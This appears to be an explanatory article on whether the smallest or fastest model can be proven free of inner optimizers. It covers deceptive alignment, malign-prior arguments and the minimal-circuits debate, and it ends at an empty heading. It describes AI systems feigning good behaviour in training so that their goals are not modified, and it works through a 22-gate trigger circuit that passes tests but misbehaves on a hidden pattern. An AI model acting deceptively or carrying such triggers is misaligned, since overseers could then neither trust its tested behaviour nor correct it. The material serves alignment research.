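# Can a Small or Fast Model Be Proved Free of Inner Optimizers?

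## Inner optimizers, program length and circuit size

An inner optimizer is a machine-learning model, or part of one, that searches among options for those that score well on an objective of its own. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their makers intend. Engineers train a machine-learning model rather than write it line by line. They pick a measure of performance and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model scores well on a set of examples. A good score shows that the model behaves well on those examples, but not why. A model with a goal of its own might score as well as one that only does the task.

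Some researchers hoped to rule out inner optimizers by selecting the smallest or fastest model that does the task. If pursuing a hidden goal takes extra computation, that model should not pursue one. Whether anyone can prove this depends on what "small" means and on which of several quite different claims the proof has to establish.

### Models that search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective function represented inside the system. A training algorithm fits this definition because it searches through settings of a model's parameters, and so does a planning program that compares routes. A bottle cap doesn't fit because it runs no search itself, even though a person searched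 through possible designs to find one that keeps water in the bottle.

A training algorithm may produce a model that is itself an optimizer, or an "inner optimizer". Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and earlier writing called it a "daemon". Some tasks don't require an inner optimizer. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a table that stores a separate answer for every input never searches for anything. But the strongest chess programs of the time relied on a hand-coded search through possible moves, and a network that learned to play well without that help would plausibly have to learn something similar.

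The definition concerns a model's internal structure, not its behaviour, which matters for proofs. The 2019 paper acknowledges that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and Evan Hubinger, its lead author, called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). Proving that a model contains no optimizer therefore requires an exact definition of the term first.

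Inner optimizers are a concern because their objectives may differ from the ones their trainers intended. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trained to find the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. Only testing the agent in a maze with blue doors and other red objects would show which objective it learned.

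Their more troubling case is deceptive alignment, in which a model has a different objective, has worked out what training rewards, and performs well so that training won't change its objective. In their toy example, a robot moves on a three-by-three grid. The trainers want it to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. Training covers only the first two runs. If the robot heads for B during training, the training algorithm rewrites its objective and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its objective and reaches B in the remaining three.

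Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this to happen. The model must have an objective that extends beyond the next update to its parameters, have some understanding of what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to go away eventually. The term "deceptive model" is broader. It covers any model that behaves well in training but pursues a different goal on some inputs outside training, whatever the reason. The grid robot fits this definition. Read literally, the definition also covers an agent that learned to chase red things.

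### Short programs and small circuits

A program is a finite string of bits that a computer can run, and the obvious measure of its size is its length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) stress in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that K(x) puts no limit on how long the program may run.

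Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of programs, show that a short program can take many steps to finish. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. With five states and two symbols, the table has ten entries with 21 possible values each, so there are 21¹⁰ or 16,679,880,978,201 such machines, and a 44-bit number can identify any one of them. One of these machines, started on a blank tape, halts after 47,176,870 steps. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that none of the others runs longer before halting.

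By the same count, 56 bits suffice to name a six-state machine, twelve more than for a five-state machine. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that in June 2025 a contributor known only as mxdys found a six-state machine that halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, a number too large for ordinary notation. It is a tower of exponents, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on, whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos.

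A circuit's size, unlike a program's length, limits how long it runs. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates with no loops. Bits enter on input wires, each gate computes the AND, OR or NOT of the bits that reach it, and a final gate gives the output. Trevisan (2008), in *Notes for Lecture 2*, measures a circuit's size by counting its two-input AND and OR gates, leaving out NOT gates. Because there are no loops, each gate computes once per input, so a circuit of s gates runs in about s steps.

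A circuit's size also limits the length of its description. For each gate, the description records where the two inputs come from, whether each input is negated, and whether the gate is an AND or an OR. According to Trevisan, a circuit with n input wires and s gates needs 2 log₂(n + s) + 3 bits per gate, or about s log s bits in total. A circuit with 10,000 gates and 100 inputs takes roughly 296,000 bits, or 37 kilobytes.

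A small circuit is therefore quick to run and fairly short to write down, whereas a short program may run for so long that, in practice, it never finishes. Trevisan also shows how to turn a program into a circuit for inputs of one fixed length. A program that takes t steps becomes a circuit with on the order of t² gates, so a thousand steps give about a million gates, up to a constant factor. A fast program thus always has a reasonably small circuit, which makes circuit size closer to a measure of running time than of program length.

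Circuits are much simpler than the neural networks that companies train. But Goldberg and colleagues describe a circuit as a discrete analogue of a neural network if each gate compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold.

### What the specification leaves out

A circuit with n inputs and one output computes a function, which a truth table describes completely with one row for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. For 20 inputs the table has 1,048,576 rows. Every such table has a circuit that computes it, though not always a small one. Trevisan's general construction needs at most 2,097,149 gates for any 20-input function, and his counting argument shows that some of these functions need more than 13,000.

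With 100 input bits, the truth table has more than 10³⁰ rows. No training process supplies that many, so the training examples cover only some of the possible inputs. A specification lists inputs and the right output for each, and it is partial if it omits some possible inputs. A smallest circuit for a specification gives the right output on every listed input with as few gates as possible. It may output anything on the unlisted inputs.

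Deceptive behaviour is possible only on inputs that the specification leaves open. A circuit that matches a full truth table gives the right answer on every input, even if it runs a search internally. If the specification covers only some inputs, the circuit may be right on all of those and deliberately wrong on others.

### The trigger circuit

Building such a circuit takes very few gates. We start with any correct circuit, call its output y, and choose 20 of its input wires and a pattern of zeros and ones for them.

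The circuit first detects the pattern. A NOT gate on each chosen wire where the pattern has a zero ensures that all 20 wires carry a one exactly when the pattern is present. AND gates then combine the 20 wires into a single output, m. This takes 19 AND gates, because each two-input gate reduces the number of wires left to combine by one.

The next step flips the output whenever m is one. The new output should be one when exactly one of y and m is one. The formula (y OR m) AND NOT (y AND m) computes this with three gates, one OR and two ANDs. The whole addition uses at most 22 gates.

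Adding 22 gates to a circuit of 10,000 makes it 0.22 per cent larger. If the inputs are random, the 20-bit pattern appears once in every 1,048,576 on average, so a tester who tries 10,000 of them has about a one per cent chance of seeing a wrong answer. Each further bit in the pattern requires one more gate and halves the chance that a random input will match. A 40-bit pattern needs 42 gates and appears about once in a trillion inputs.

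The added gates don't search for anything, so the trigger circuit is not an inner optimizer, and it has no goal in any interesting sense. It resembles deception only in its outward behaviour, which is good under test and bad on a chosen signal. The circuit passes the specification exactly when the specification lists no input that contains the pattern.

### Hard questions and impossible ones

The theory of computation distinguishes problems that no algorithm can solve from problems that take too long to solve. A type of yes-or-no question is decidable if a single algorithm answers it correctly for every input, and undecidable otherwise. The classic example of an undecidable question is the halting problem, which is to determine from a program's code whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

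An undecidable problem has no algorithm that is correct on every input, but particular cases may still be solvable. Blanchard and colleagues reduced the five-state machines to 181,385,789 representatives and determined whether each one halts. Thirteen needed individual proofs.

The important difference among decidable questions is whether they can be answered quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The running example is an exam timetable.

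- P is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer quickly. "Does this timetable make any student sit two exams at once?" is in P.
- NP is the class of questions whose yes-answers are quick to check, given the right evidence. "Is there a clash-free timetable with ten slots?" is in NP, because anyone who has such a timetable can produce it.
- coNP is the mirror image, with no-answers that are quick to check. "Does every ten-slot timetable contain a clash?" is in coNP, because a single clash-free timetable refutes it.
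- A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so that a quick algorithm for it would yield quick algorithms for all the rest. Finding out whether a clash-free timetable exists is NP-hard.

Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, meaning that some NP questions have no quick algorithm. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) notes that nobody has proved this since the question arose in 1971, and the question was still open at the end of November 2026. Showing that a problem is NP-hard is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that it has no quick general solution.

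The form of the input matters as well. An algorithm that is fast relative to the length of a full truth table may be useless in practice, because the table doubles in length with every extra input bit, while a circuit for the same function may fit in a few kilobytes.

### Three questions about small models

Three questions are easy to confuse in discussions of small models: whether the smallest model that meets a specification is safe, whether anyone can check if a given model of any size is safe, and whether anyone can find the smallest model.

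Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. A proof that smallest circuits are never deceptive would not show that any particular circuit is deceptive, and it would rule out deception only in circuits already known to be smallest. The trigger circuit, for example, cannot be a smallest circuit, because the correct circuit inside it meets the same specification with fewer gates. But an engineer who receives the finished network, with the extra gates mixed in among the rest, does not know that a smaller one exists. Christiano's *Open question* (2018), which asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon, raises an extreme version of this difficulty. Cryptographic methods might scramble a circuit so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could turn it into a smaller one that still solves the problem, even if one exists.

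If a circuit has 20 inputs and the right answer is known for all 1,048,576 cases, an engineer can run every case and find any trigger in the circuit. This will not show what the smallest circuits for other tasks contain. A quick method for finding smallest circuits would produce the circuit but would not show what it does on inputs that the specification omits.

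## The argument that short programs are dangerous and small circuits are not

The hope that small circuits are safe came from contrasting them with short programs. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote in *Open question* that he was fairly sure daemons were a problem for a prediction method that favours short programs, and he blamed "too much compute". If he was right about the cause, selecting for circuits that compute as little as possible looks like a natural solution. The case for small circuits therefore relies on an older argument against short programs. That argument is strange, and several people who have studied it closely don't accept it.

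### Prediction by short programs

The older argument concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that uses every possible program at once. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains how it works. Every Turing machine that prints a string when run with no input gets a weight, which halves with each extra bit in the machine's description. The probability of a string is the total weight of the machines that print it. To predict the bit after 0101, one compares the total for 01010 with the total for 01011.

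A prior is the set of weights someone gives to hypotheses before seeing any data. A simplicity prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length and ignores its running time. The one in Xu's recipe is called the "Solomonoff prior" or "universal prior". It gives a 100-bit program 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit program, even if the shorter one runs for a trillion years and the longer one for a second.

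In the formal version of the method in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the candidates are rules that assign probabilities to sequences. The candidates are numbered in a fixed list, and candidate i has weight 2^(−K(i)). If some computable probability distribution generates the data, the weighted mixture of all the candidates is guaranteed to predict the data accurately after enough observations.

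Suppose a predictor loses one bit when it assigns probability 1/2 to the outcome that occurs, two bits when it assigns 1/4, and so on. Over any sequence, the mixture loses at most k bits more than a candidate that starts with weight 2⁻ᵏ. This limits the total extra loss, but not when it occurs. If k is 1,000 and the true candidate is always certain of the next bit, the mixture could still assign the truth a probability of 1/1,024 on a hundred occasions, losing ten bits each time. Anyone who wanted to mislead the people relying on the mixture would need only one such error at the right time.

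*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes two well-known problems with this method: its prior is not computable, so nobody can run it, and the prior's weights depend on which universal Turing machine (a machine that can run any program) defines program length. Alignment researchers still discuss the method because they see it as a clean model of learning that favours simple explanations. Christiano thinks almost all realistic learning procedures have a strong bias towards simple explanations.

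### How planners get into short programs

Christiano made the case against the prior in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, and Xu later filled in many of the steps. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a setting in which the prior might matter. A person in a sealed room will think for a year and then produce some bits. Instead of waiting, other people use the universal prior to predict the bits and act on the prediction.

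Many programs predict such a person correctly. A program might simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the entire universe from its beginning, and then output what the person writes. The prior depends only on a program's length, not on how much computation it uses, and the starting conditions of a universe may take far fewer bits to write down than the state of one room with a person in it. However, the program must also specify where in the universe to find the person, which partly offsets this advantage.

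Xu adds a more roundabout candidate, a program that simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and outputs whatever they predict. A toy example shows why such an indirect program could be the shortest. In an invented programming language, the programmer must type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quotation marks. Printing "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters. But the language also has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as ordinary Python, and printing the same message through exec takes only 66. The gap widens as programs get longer, so nearly every shortest program in the invented language is a Python program inside an exec call. If the invented language had some safety feature that Python lacks, its shortest programs would not have that feature.

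Simulating another universe leads to planners because simple laws seem to be enough for life. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. He guesses about 4 bytes for the rule, 8 for a starting pattern that eventually produces intelligent life, and 2 for an instruction specifying which cell to read and how often. He rounds the total up to 16 bytes and suggests a range of 10 to 1,000.

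If such a program runs for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve in it, spread, and work out the laws of their universe. They would notice that these laws are simple, so programs that simulate their universe have substantial weight in the prior. They could control a share of the predictions in any world where people use the prior by controlling the cells that such a program is likely to read. If they care about those worlds, their best plan is to predict accurately until an important decision depends on the prediction, and then predict whatever serves them.

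These beings also have an advantage over an honest program, because they don't need to predict well everywhere. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours them, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to interest them. By ignoring all other cases, the beings can concentrate their weight on these, which gains them 20 to 30 bits for the choice of universe and 10 for the choice of decision.

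An advantage of 30 to 40 bits is large if everything else is equal, but it is small compared with the other uncertainties in the argument. Xu reports that the shortest program for the Game of Life takes 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. The difference between 6 and 96 bytes is 720 bits, which changes the program's weight by a factor of more than 10²¹⁶. Xu uses the lowest figure, arguing that the beings would aim at worlds whose version of the prior suits them. That would be a reasonable strategy, but it makes the conclusion depend on how many such worlds there are and what the beings could do to them, which nobody has estimated.

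### Objections and replies

An obvious objection is that a treacherous program, which predicts correctly up to some point and then switches, should be longer than one that never switches, because it has to specify the switch. This is true of anything built like the trigger circuit, whose switch takes 22 gates of its own. Xu replies that the program specifies only laws and a starting pattern, and the beings who emerge decide for themselves when to stop cooperating. Their scheming takes an enormous amount of running time but adds nothing to the program's length. The reply seems right, and it is also the best reason to expect circuits to be different, since a circuit would need gates for every step of the scheming.

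Another objection is that the inhabitants of the simulated universe cannot observe which cell, if any, the program reads. The rule that turns the universe's state into printed bits is part of the program, and nothing inside the universe has to depend on it. The inhabitants may also evolve too late, since a simple rule would start reading at the first moment. Xu replies that they could guess at the simplest rules and use many channels at once. He also cites Christiano's point that the honest program needs a complicated rule too, because it must pick out what one person types, starting at a particular time. The inhabitants' rule only has to be simple by comparison. This is a fair answer to the claim that the attack is impossible, but it doesn't show that the attack succeeds, which depends on which of the two rules takes fewer bits.

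Xu also considers two reasons the beings might not bother. The first is that simulating other universes to find out who uses the prior, and for what, would take a lot of resources. He replies that a civilization with vast resources would need to do this only once to gain influence in many places. The second is that many civilizations pulling in different directions might cancel out each other's efforts. He replies that the prior's weights fall so steeply with program length that one simple universe may dominate any given decision. Even a hundred equal rivals could agree that each will act with a probability of one per cent, so that each gets a hundredth of the influence on average.

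The blogger nostalgebraist raised a deeper difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The beings live inside a program, so they can compute only what programs can compute, and the universal prior is not computable. They can influence that prior, but they can't simulate anyone who uses it, so they can't foresee how it will be used. At best they can simulate people who use a practical substitute. But a practical substitute would favour programs that finish quickly, so it would give almost no weight to the beings' universe, a very slow program that also computes galaxies irrelevant to the prediction.

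A commenter replied that influence doesn't require a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how the government will weigh their advice, and can exploit the guess, without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist objected that when a system contains a model of itself, a small error in the model can change the system's behaviour completely, so one can't assume that a good approximation is enough. The expert example does show that partial knowledge is often enough for manipulation, but it doesn't show whether that holds across universes, for beings who never receive any feedback.

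Some sceptics have partly changed their minds. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) responds to a comparison that Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to these debates, had raised with him. To predict our observations, an honest program must specify laws of physics, starting conditions and a pointer to our place in the universe. A program that goes through the simulators must specify laws, starting conditions and a pointer to one of their simulations of us. If the laws are the same, neither program is obviously shorter. The program that goes through the simulators may even need a shorter pointer, because they would simulate only places where someone makes decisions, whereas an honest pointer must pick out such a place from all the stars and dust clouds.

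Wyeth now thinks the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed", but he lists what it requires. The simulators' universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may take too many bits. The simulators must care a great deal about other universes and have plenty of spare computing power. Their hypothesis also loses weight as time passes without any intervention. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

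### Whether running time is the cause

Most of these replies and counter-replies depend on numbers that nobody knows. For small circuits, though, the important disagreement is about what causes the problem. Xu and Christiano both attribute it to a prior that ignores running time. Xu suggests that a prior that penalizes running time might give less weight to simulated civilizations, which need a long time to evolve and to understand their physics before they can predict anything.

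David Matolcsi disagrees about the cause. His essay *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) describes a superintelligent oracle whose owners ask whether they should go to war with an alien civilization or give in to its demands. The oracle reasons that someone could run millions of short simulations of an oracle at this kind of moment with little computation, so it is probably in one of them. It then works out what the simulators are likely to want and expects to observe whatever they would arrange. Its answer therefore serves the simulators, even though it never weighed programs by their length. A review posted beneath Xu's essay similarly argues that a predictor is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, frames its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations, and can reason well enough to study possible simulators. On this account,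 penalizing running time gives no protection, and neural networks could have the problem too.

The two accounts have different implications for circuits. If unlimited running time causes the danger, limiting the number of gates should remove it. If good enough reasoning causes it, the limit helps only with tasks that a circuit can do without such reasoning. Matolcsi's oracle is a predictor for very hard questions, and the smallest circuit for those might have to reason about a great deal. His argument doesn't settle whether it would also have to reason about simulators.

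The commenter who answered nostalgebraist conceded that a prediction method that wastes no computation should have no trouble with daemons, because a daemon could not predict better than the honest alternatives with the same amount of computation. The commenter added that the methods people actually build are not that efficient. The concession is close to Christiano's conjecture about circuits.

### The conjecture and the reasons for it

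Christiano suspected that the fastest way to solve any particular problem doesn't involve a daemon. To make this precise, he asked instead about the smallest circuit that solves a problem, such as the one that predicts his own behaviour to some level of accuracy. He offered two intuitions for thinking that the smallest circuit can't be a daemon.

One argument is that a daemon's reasoning about its goal uses gates without improving the output. Imagine a circuit of 10,000 gates in which 2,000 work out whether predicting well would serve the daemon's goal, and the other 8,000 do the predicting. On every input in the specification, the 2,000 gates output yes, so a constant yes could replace them. The new circuit would be a fifth smaller and give the same output on every specified input, but it would lack the gates that could make it stop predicting well. The circuit with the daemon was therefore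 not the smallest.

Christiano's other intuition is that if a daemon predicts well, some of its gates compute the prediction. Those gates form a smaller circuit inside the larger one, so one could keep them and discard the rest. This version of the argument doesn't depend on finding a point at which the daemon decides whether to cooperate.

Both intuitions rely on a circuit whose planning can be cleanly separated from its predicting. In a circuit that has to be small, the same gates might do both, as a single multiplier can serve several parts of a calculator, and removing the planning would then damage the predictions. Christiano acknowledged that the parts could be tangled in an extremely complex way. The conjecture could still hold, because it requires only that some smaller circuit exists. That circuit could be completely different, and nobody needs a method for finding it.

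He also acknowledged that the terms were loose, and said the first and most serious difficulty was understanding what the question means. He would accept a convincing account of why daemons arise that clearly doesn't apply to smallest circuits. He didn't expect a clean definition of "contains daemons" followed by a proof that some circuit contains none.

### What deletion proves about the trigger circuit

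If the trigger circuit meets the specification, no listed input contains the 20-bit pattern. The signal m, which detects the pattern, is then zero on every listed input, so we can delete the detector and replace m with a permanent zero without changing the circuit's output on those inputs.

The formula for the output was (y OR m) AND NOT (y AND m), where y is the right answer. With m fixed at zero, y OR m is y, while y AND m is always zero, so its negation is always one. The formula therefore reduces to y AND one, which is y, so the three flipping gates can be removed along with the 19 that detected the pattern. The smaller circuit agrees with the old one on every specified input and is also right on the inputs where the old one was wrong.

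The same step works for any circuit and gives a small theorem. In a smallest circuit, no gate can output the same value on every specified input. If one did, we could replace it with a constant, and the smaller circuit would still meet the specification. Two gates also can't agree on every specified input, because the earlier one could then replace the later one. (The same holds if they always disagree, since NOT gates are free.) A smallest circuit therefore can't contain a gate that only signals "this is still training", because that gate would output 1 throughout training.

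The result holds, but it covers only gates that are idle in training, not bad behaviour that needs no extra gates. The maze agent that learned to reach red things when its trainers wanted it to reach doors shows how such behaviour can arise. Suppose a circuit should output one if the agent should approach the object ahead. Input a is one if the object is a door, and input b is one if it is red. In training every door is red and nothing else is, so the specification lists only two cases: the output should be one when a and b are both one, and zero when both are zero.

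A circuit that outputs the input a unchanged meets this specification with no gates, and so does one that outputs b. The first approaches doors and the second approaches red things, and no measure of size can distinguish them.

The problem is worse if the trainers wanted the agent to approach only red doors. The right rule is then a AND b, which takes one gate. The two circuits without gates still meet the specification, so they are still the smallest, but each is wrong on an input outside it. One approaches blue doors, and the other approaches red objects that aren't doors. Selecting the smallest circuit therefore guarantees a mistake that the one-gate circuit would avoid. Neither circuit searches for anything, so they don't refute the conjecture about daemons, but they show that a smallest circuit can be wrong on inputs the specification doesn't list, even when it has no gates to delete.

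### Problems that have agents in them

Several commenters on *Open question* tried to refute the conjecture by choosing a problem that already involves an agent. One proposed a circuit that takes the description of any Turing machine and outputs the machine's successive states for a fixed, very large number of steps. If the smallest such circuit is given the description of a machine that simulates a person, the circuit's computation simulates someone with goals.

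Another commenter's example is closer to the original worry. We play a series of games against an opponent and train a circuit to predict the opponent's moves. To predict well, the circuit has to contain something like a model of the opponent, which is already an adversary. To address the possible objection that we asked for an adversary, the commenter changed the example so that the opponent knows the later games will differ from the training games. During training, it imitates a different agent, chosen so that our best response to that agent is easy to exploit. The smallest circuit that fits the training games contains that agent, so we win in training but lose afterwards.

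In both examples the agent comes from the problem itself. Christiano said he expected to need an assumption that the problem is "generic", which would exclude problems with goal-directed agents built into them. This assumption protects the conjecture from these examples, but it may exclude too much. Christiano's own illustration, a circuit that predicts his behaviour, has an agent in it, and so does the problem of predicting what a person would write after a year in a sealed room. If "generic" rules out every task that involves people, a proof would cover few of the tasks that make inner optimizers worrying. A useful definition of "generic" would have to separate an agent that the task requires from an agent that the selection process introduced, and nobody in the thread gave such a definition.

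Another suggestion was to say that a circuit contains a daemon if it shows more optimization than the task requires, but the commenter who raised it also gave a counterexample. Suppose the task is to predict a capable agent whose action is replaced by a random one, for example, 5 per cent of the time, and the prediction only has to be right with high probability. The smallest circuit won't use gates to memorize the random actions. It will output what the agent would have done without the noise, and so it will pursue the agent's goals more effectively than the noisy agent does. The proposed definition would therefore count this harmless circuit as containing a daemon, only because it leaves out the noise.

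### Upstream and downstream daemons

The most consequential objection came from Wei Dai, and it began with human evolution, which Christiano had listed as another process with a daemon problem. Evolution selects for inclusive fitness, roughly the number of copies of one's genes that survive in later generations, yet people want good food, friends and allies. Dai pointed out that this mismatch comes from too little compute. A creature that wanted only to maximize its fitness would have to work out from first principles that it should eat, and early humans' brains weren't capable of that. Wanting food directly took less computation.

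The same reasoning should apply to circuits. Suppose we look for the smallest circuit that does as well as humans at spreading its genes in some range of environments. Building in the useful subgoals would take fewer gates than having the circuit derive them from fitness each time. The smallest circuit would then optimize for those subgoals, even in a new environment where they no longer help. By this argument, selecting for small size produces the daemon.

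Christiano agreed, and distinguished two kinds of daemon. If X is what training rewards, an upstream daemon directly pursues something that leads to X in training, as eating led to reproduction. A downstream daemon pursues something that X leads to. For example, a daemon that wants to survive might produce X because it has worked out that only models that produce X survive. In Hubinger and colleagues' examples, the agent that chases red things is upstream, and the grid robot that goes to corner A to keep its objective is downstream.

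The intuition that cutting out a daemon's motives makes a circuit smaller works only for downstream daemons. A downstream daemon has a chain of reasoning that ends in "so I should produce X", and one can replace the chain with its conclusion. An upstream daemon produces X because of its goal, without such a chain, so a circuit without that goal has to get X in some other way, which may take more gates. Christiano accepted that his arguments plausibly apply only to downstream daemons.

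He thought upstream daemons were much more likely but also much easier to deal with, because the natural response is to test a model in a wider range of situations. The red-chasing agent would fail such a test openly, since it has no reason to hide anything. A downstream daemon looks for the first chance to defect unnoticed, so wider tests may show only that it behaves well in tests. The narrower conjecture would therefore be useful, since it covers the kind of daemon that testing is least likely to catch.

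Dai was less confident about the upstream kind. A wider test may reveal a failure without showing anyone how to fix it, and a less careful project might take the lead in the meantime. Christiano said that the distinction between upstream and downstream daemons wasn't clean, and that people usually describe daemons as starting upstream and becoming downstream as they grow more capable. For example, an agent that wants red things may become clever enough to realize that its trainers would rather it didn't, and begin to pretend. In a fixed circuit, the same gates would be used to pursue the goal directly on easy inputs and to reason about the trainers on hard ones. The deletion argument applies to the reasoning about trainers only if nothing else in the circuit depends on the gates that carry it out.

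Christiano later doubted even the narrower claim. In a comment on his own post, he described one counterargument as "reasonably convincing". In that counterargument, the smallest circuit trains a model of its own while it runs.

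## The argument that the smallest circuit can be deceptive

Evan Hubinger set out this counterargument in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), which he wrote at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano. It concerns tasks that require learning on the spot. Suppose each input to a circuit contains a few hundred labelled photographs and one unlabelled photograph, which the circuit has to label. The labels might pick out cats in one input and rusty pipes in the next. People solve problems like this by training a model on the labelled photographs and running it on the new one. If that method also uses the fewest gates, the smallest circuit for the task contains a training algorithm. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. The models the circuit trains need not be as small as possible, even though the circuit itself is.

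Hubinger concludes that, if two conditions hold, there is a single natural task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively. The first is that the smallest circuit for some set of natural tasks searches for a good policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and then runs it. The second is that the policy it finds on one of those tasks is deceptive.

### Joining many tasks into one

Hubinger describes each task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. A task T has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(x) of starting in each state x, a probability of each next state after an action, and a reward for each action in each state. A circuit is a policy if it takes a state as input and outputs an action. V_T(π) is the expected total reward of policy π on task T.

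He also assumes a yes-or-no test, C(π, x), which is true if π behaves deceptively in state x. A policy is deceptive on a task if the test is true in at least one of the task's states.

1. Take a set of N tasks and a passing mark B. Let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose average reward over the tasks, (1/N) Σ V_T(π), is at least B. Assume that π_learn searches for a policy suited to the task in front of it and then runs that policy.
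2. Assume that on one of the tasks, T_bad, the policy it finds is deceptive in some state.
3. Build a joined task T*. Its states are all the states of all N tasks, labelled so that each belongs to exactly one task. Each state keeps the actions and rewards it had before.
4. Let T* start in state x with probability p_T(x)/N, where T is the task that x belongs to. This amounts to picking one of the tasks at random and starting it as usual. Moves within a task keep their old probabilities, and moves between tasks have probability zero.
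5. The expected reward on the joined task is then V*(π) = Σ (1/N) V_T(π), which is the average in step 1. If a policy earns 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 on three tasks, it earns 0.8 on the joined one.
6. Keep the passing mark at B. A circuit passes T* exactly when it passes the average test in step 1, so π_learn is also the smallest circuit that passes T*.
7. Every state of T_bad is a state of T*. Since π_learn is deceptive in one of them, the smallest circuit for T* is deceptive.

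Several circuits may tie for smallest, as the two rules for approaching red doors did. The argument still holds, because the same circuits pass both tests, and the same ones tie for smallest. Its conclusion is then that at least one smallest circuit for T* is deceptive.

### What the proof takes for granted

The steps that join the tasks are sound, but most of the argument's content lies in its assumptions.

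| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| For some set of natural tasks, a smallest circuit searches for a policy and runs it | Assumed; plausible because people solve such tasks by training models |
| On one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy | Assumed; plausible if simple policies tend to be deceptive |
| The joined task is itself natural | Assumed; plausible because a varied environment contains many tasks |
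| The joined task has the same smallest circuits as the set | Proved |
| A smallest circuit for the joined task is deceptive | Proved, given a deceptive policy on one task |

A commenter on the post pointed out that the proof doesn't rely on any property of deception, so C could just as well test whether a policy ever turns left. The proof also doesn't require the circuit to search for anything. Without these details, it shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then some single task has a deceptive smallest circuit. The converse is trivial, since a single task is a set with one member. The commenter concluded that the proof shows two open problems are equivalent.

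Hubinger agreed that the proof generalizes, but replied that the account of search is there to make the existence of π_learn and T_bad believable, and that he would be much less confident of the corresponding assumptions in other settings. This is a fair defence, but it makes the case against small circuits only as strong as that account. Hubinger says the result shows that penalizing computation can't be the whole solution to deceptive models. The proof alone doesn't establish this, because nobody has presented a set of tasks that meets its conditions.

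Hubinger supports the assumption about deceptive policies with the older argument about short programs. If real-world data mostly follow a simplicity prior, a fast training procedure has to favour simple models to some extent. The simplest model that does a hard task may be a powerful optimizer that has a simple goal of its own and performs well because being selected helps it achieve that goal.

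But the older argument against the universal prior let programs run without a time limit, so civilizations could evolve inside them. A policy trained inside a circuit has to run on that circuit's gates. If a learner with a billion gates tries 1,000 candidate policies on ten examples each, every run of a candidate can use at most 100,000 gates, which is too few for a civilization to evolve. Hubinger's argument therefore needs a kind of deception that takes less computation, such as a policy with a simple goal that works out just enough about its situation to behave well under test. Simple policies might often be like that, but the older argument doesn't show that they are.

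The proof also has a looser standard of good behaviour than a specification, because it requires only a high enough average reward. The state in which the circuit is deceptive might never come up in training. In the discussion under his post, Hubinger gives the example of a model that performs perfectly until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. The state might also come up in training but barely affect the average. With 100,000 tasks worth at most one point each and a passing average of 0.999, a circuit could score zero on 100 tasks and still pass. If C counted such a failure as deceptive, the theorem would apply, even though anyone who checked the scores task by task would see the failure.

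### How a deceptive policy escapes deletion

The deletion argument seems to exclude a deceptive policy, since no gate in a smallest circuit can give the same output throughout training.

However, the learner represents a learned policy as values on wires, much as a computer holds a program in memory, and general-purpose gates carry out whatever policy those values describe. Suppose the search on one task finds a policy that includes a detector like the one in the trigger circuit. On the next task, the search finds a different policy, and the gates that evaluated the detector do other work. Their outputs vary over the specification as a whole, so we can't replace them with constants. Removing the detector would mean changing which policy the search finds, and that might take additional gates.

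Minimization therefore removes waste from the learner but not from what it produces. Hubinger writes that "the fastest search algorithm does not produce the fastest model". The same point casts doubt on Christiano's narrower conjecture about downstream daemons, which behave well because they have reasoned that good behaviour serves their goals. Removing that reasoning makes a circuit smaller if the reasoning has its own gates, but if it is part of a stored policy, there may be no separate gates to remove.

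*Risks from Learned Optimization* was about models that learn the wrong objective. Here, the search process that the model has learned is also a source of risk, even though, as Hubinger notes, the outer circuit is in a sense really optimizing for a policy that works.

### Lookup tables and learners

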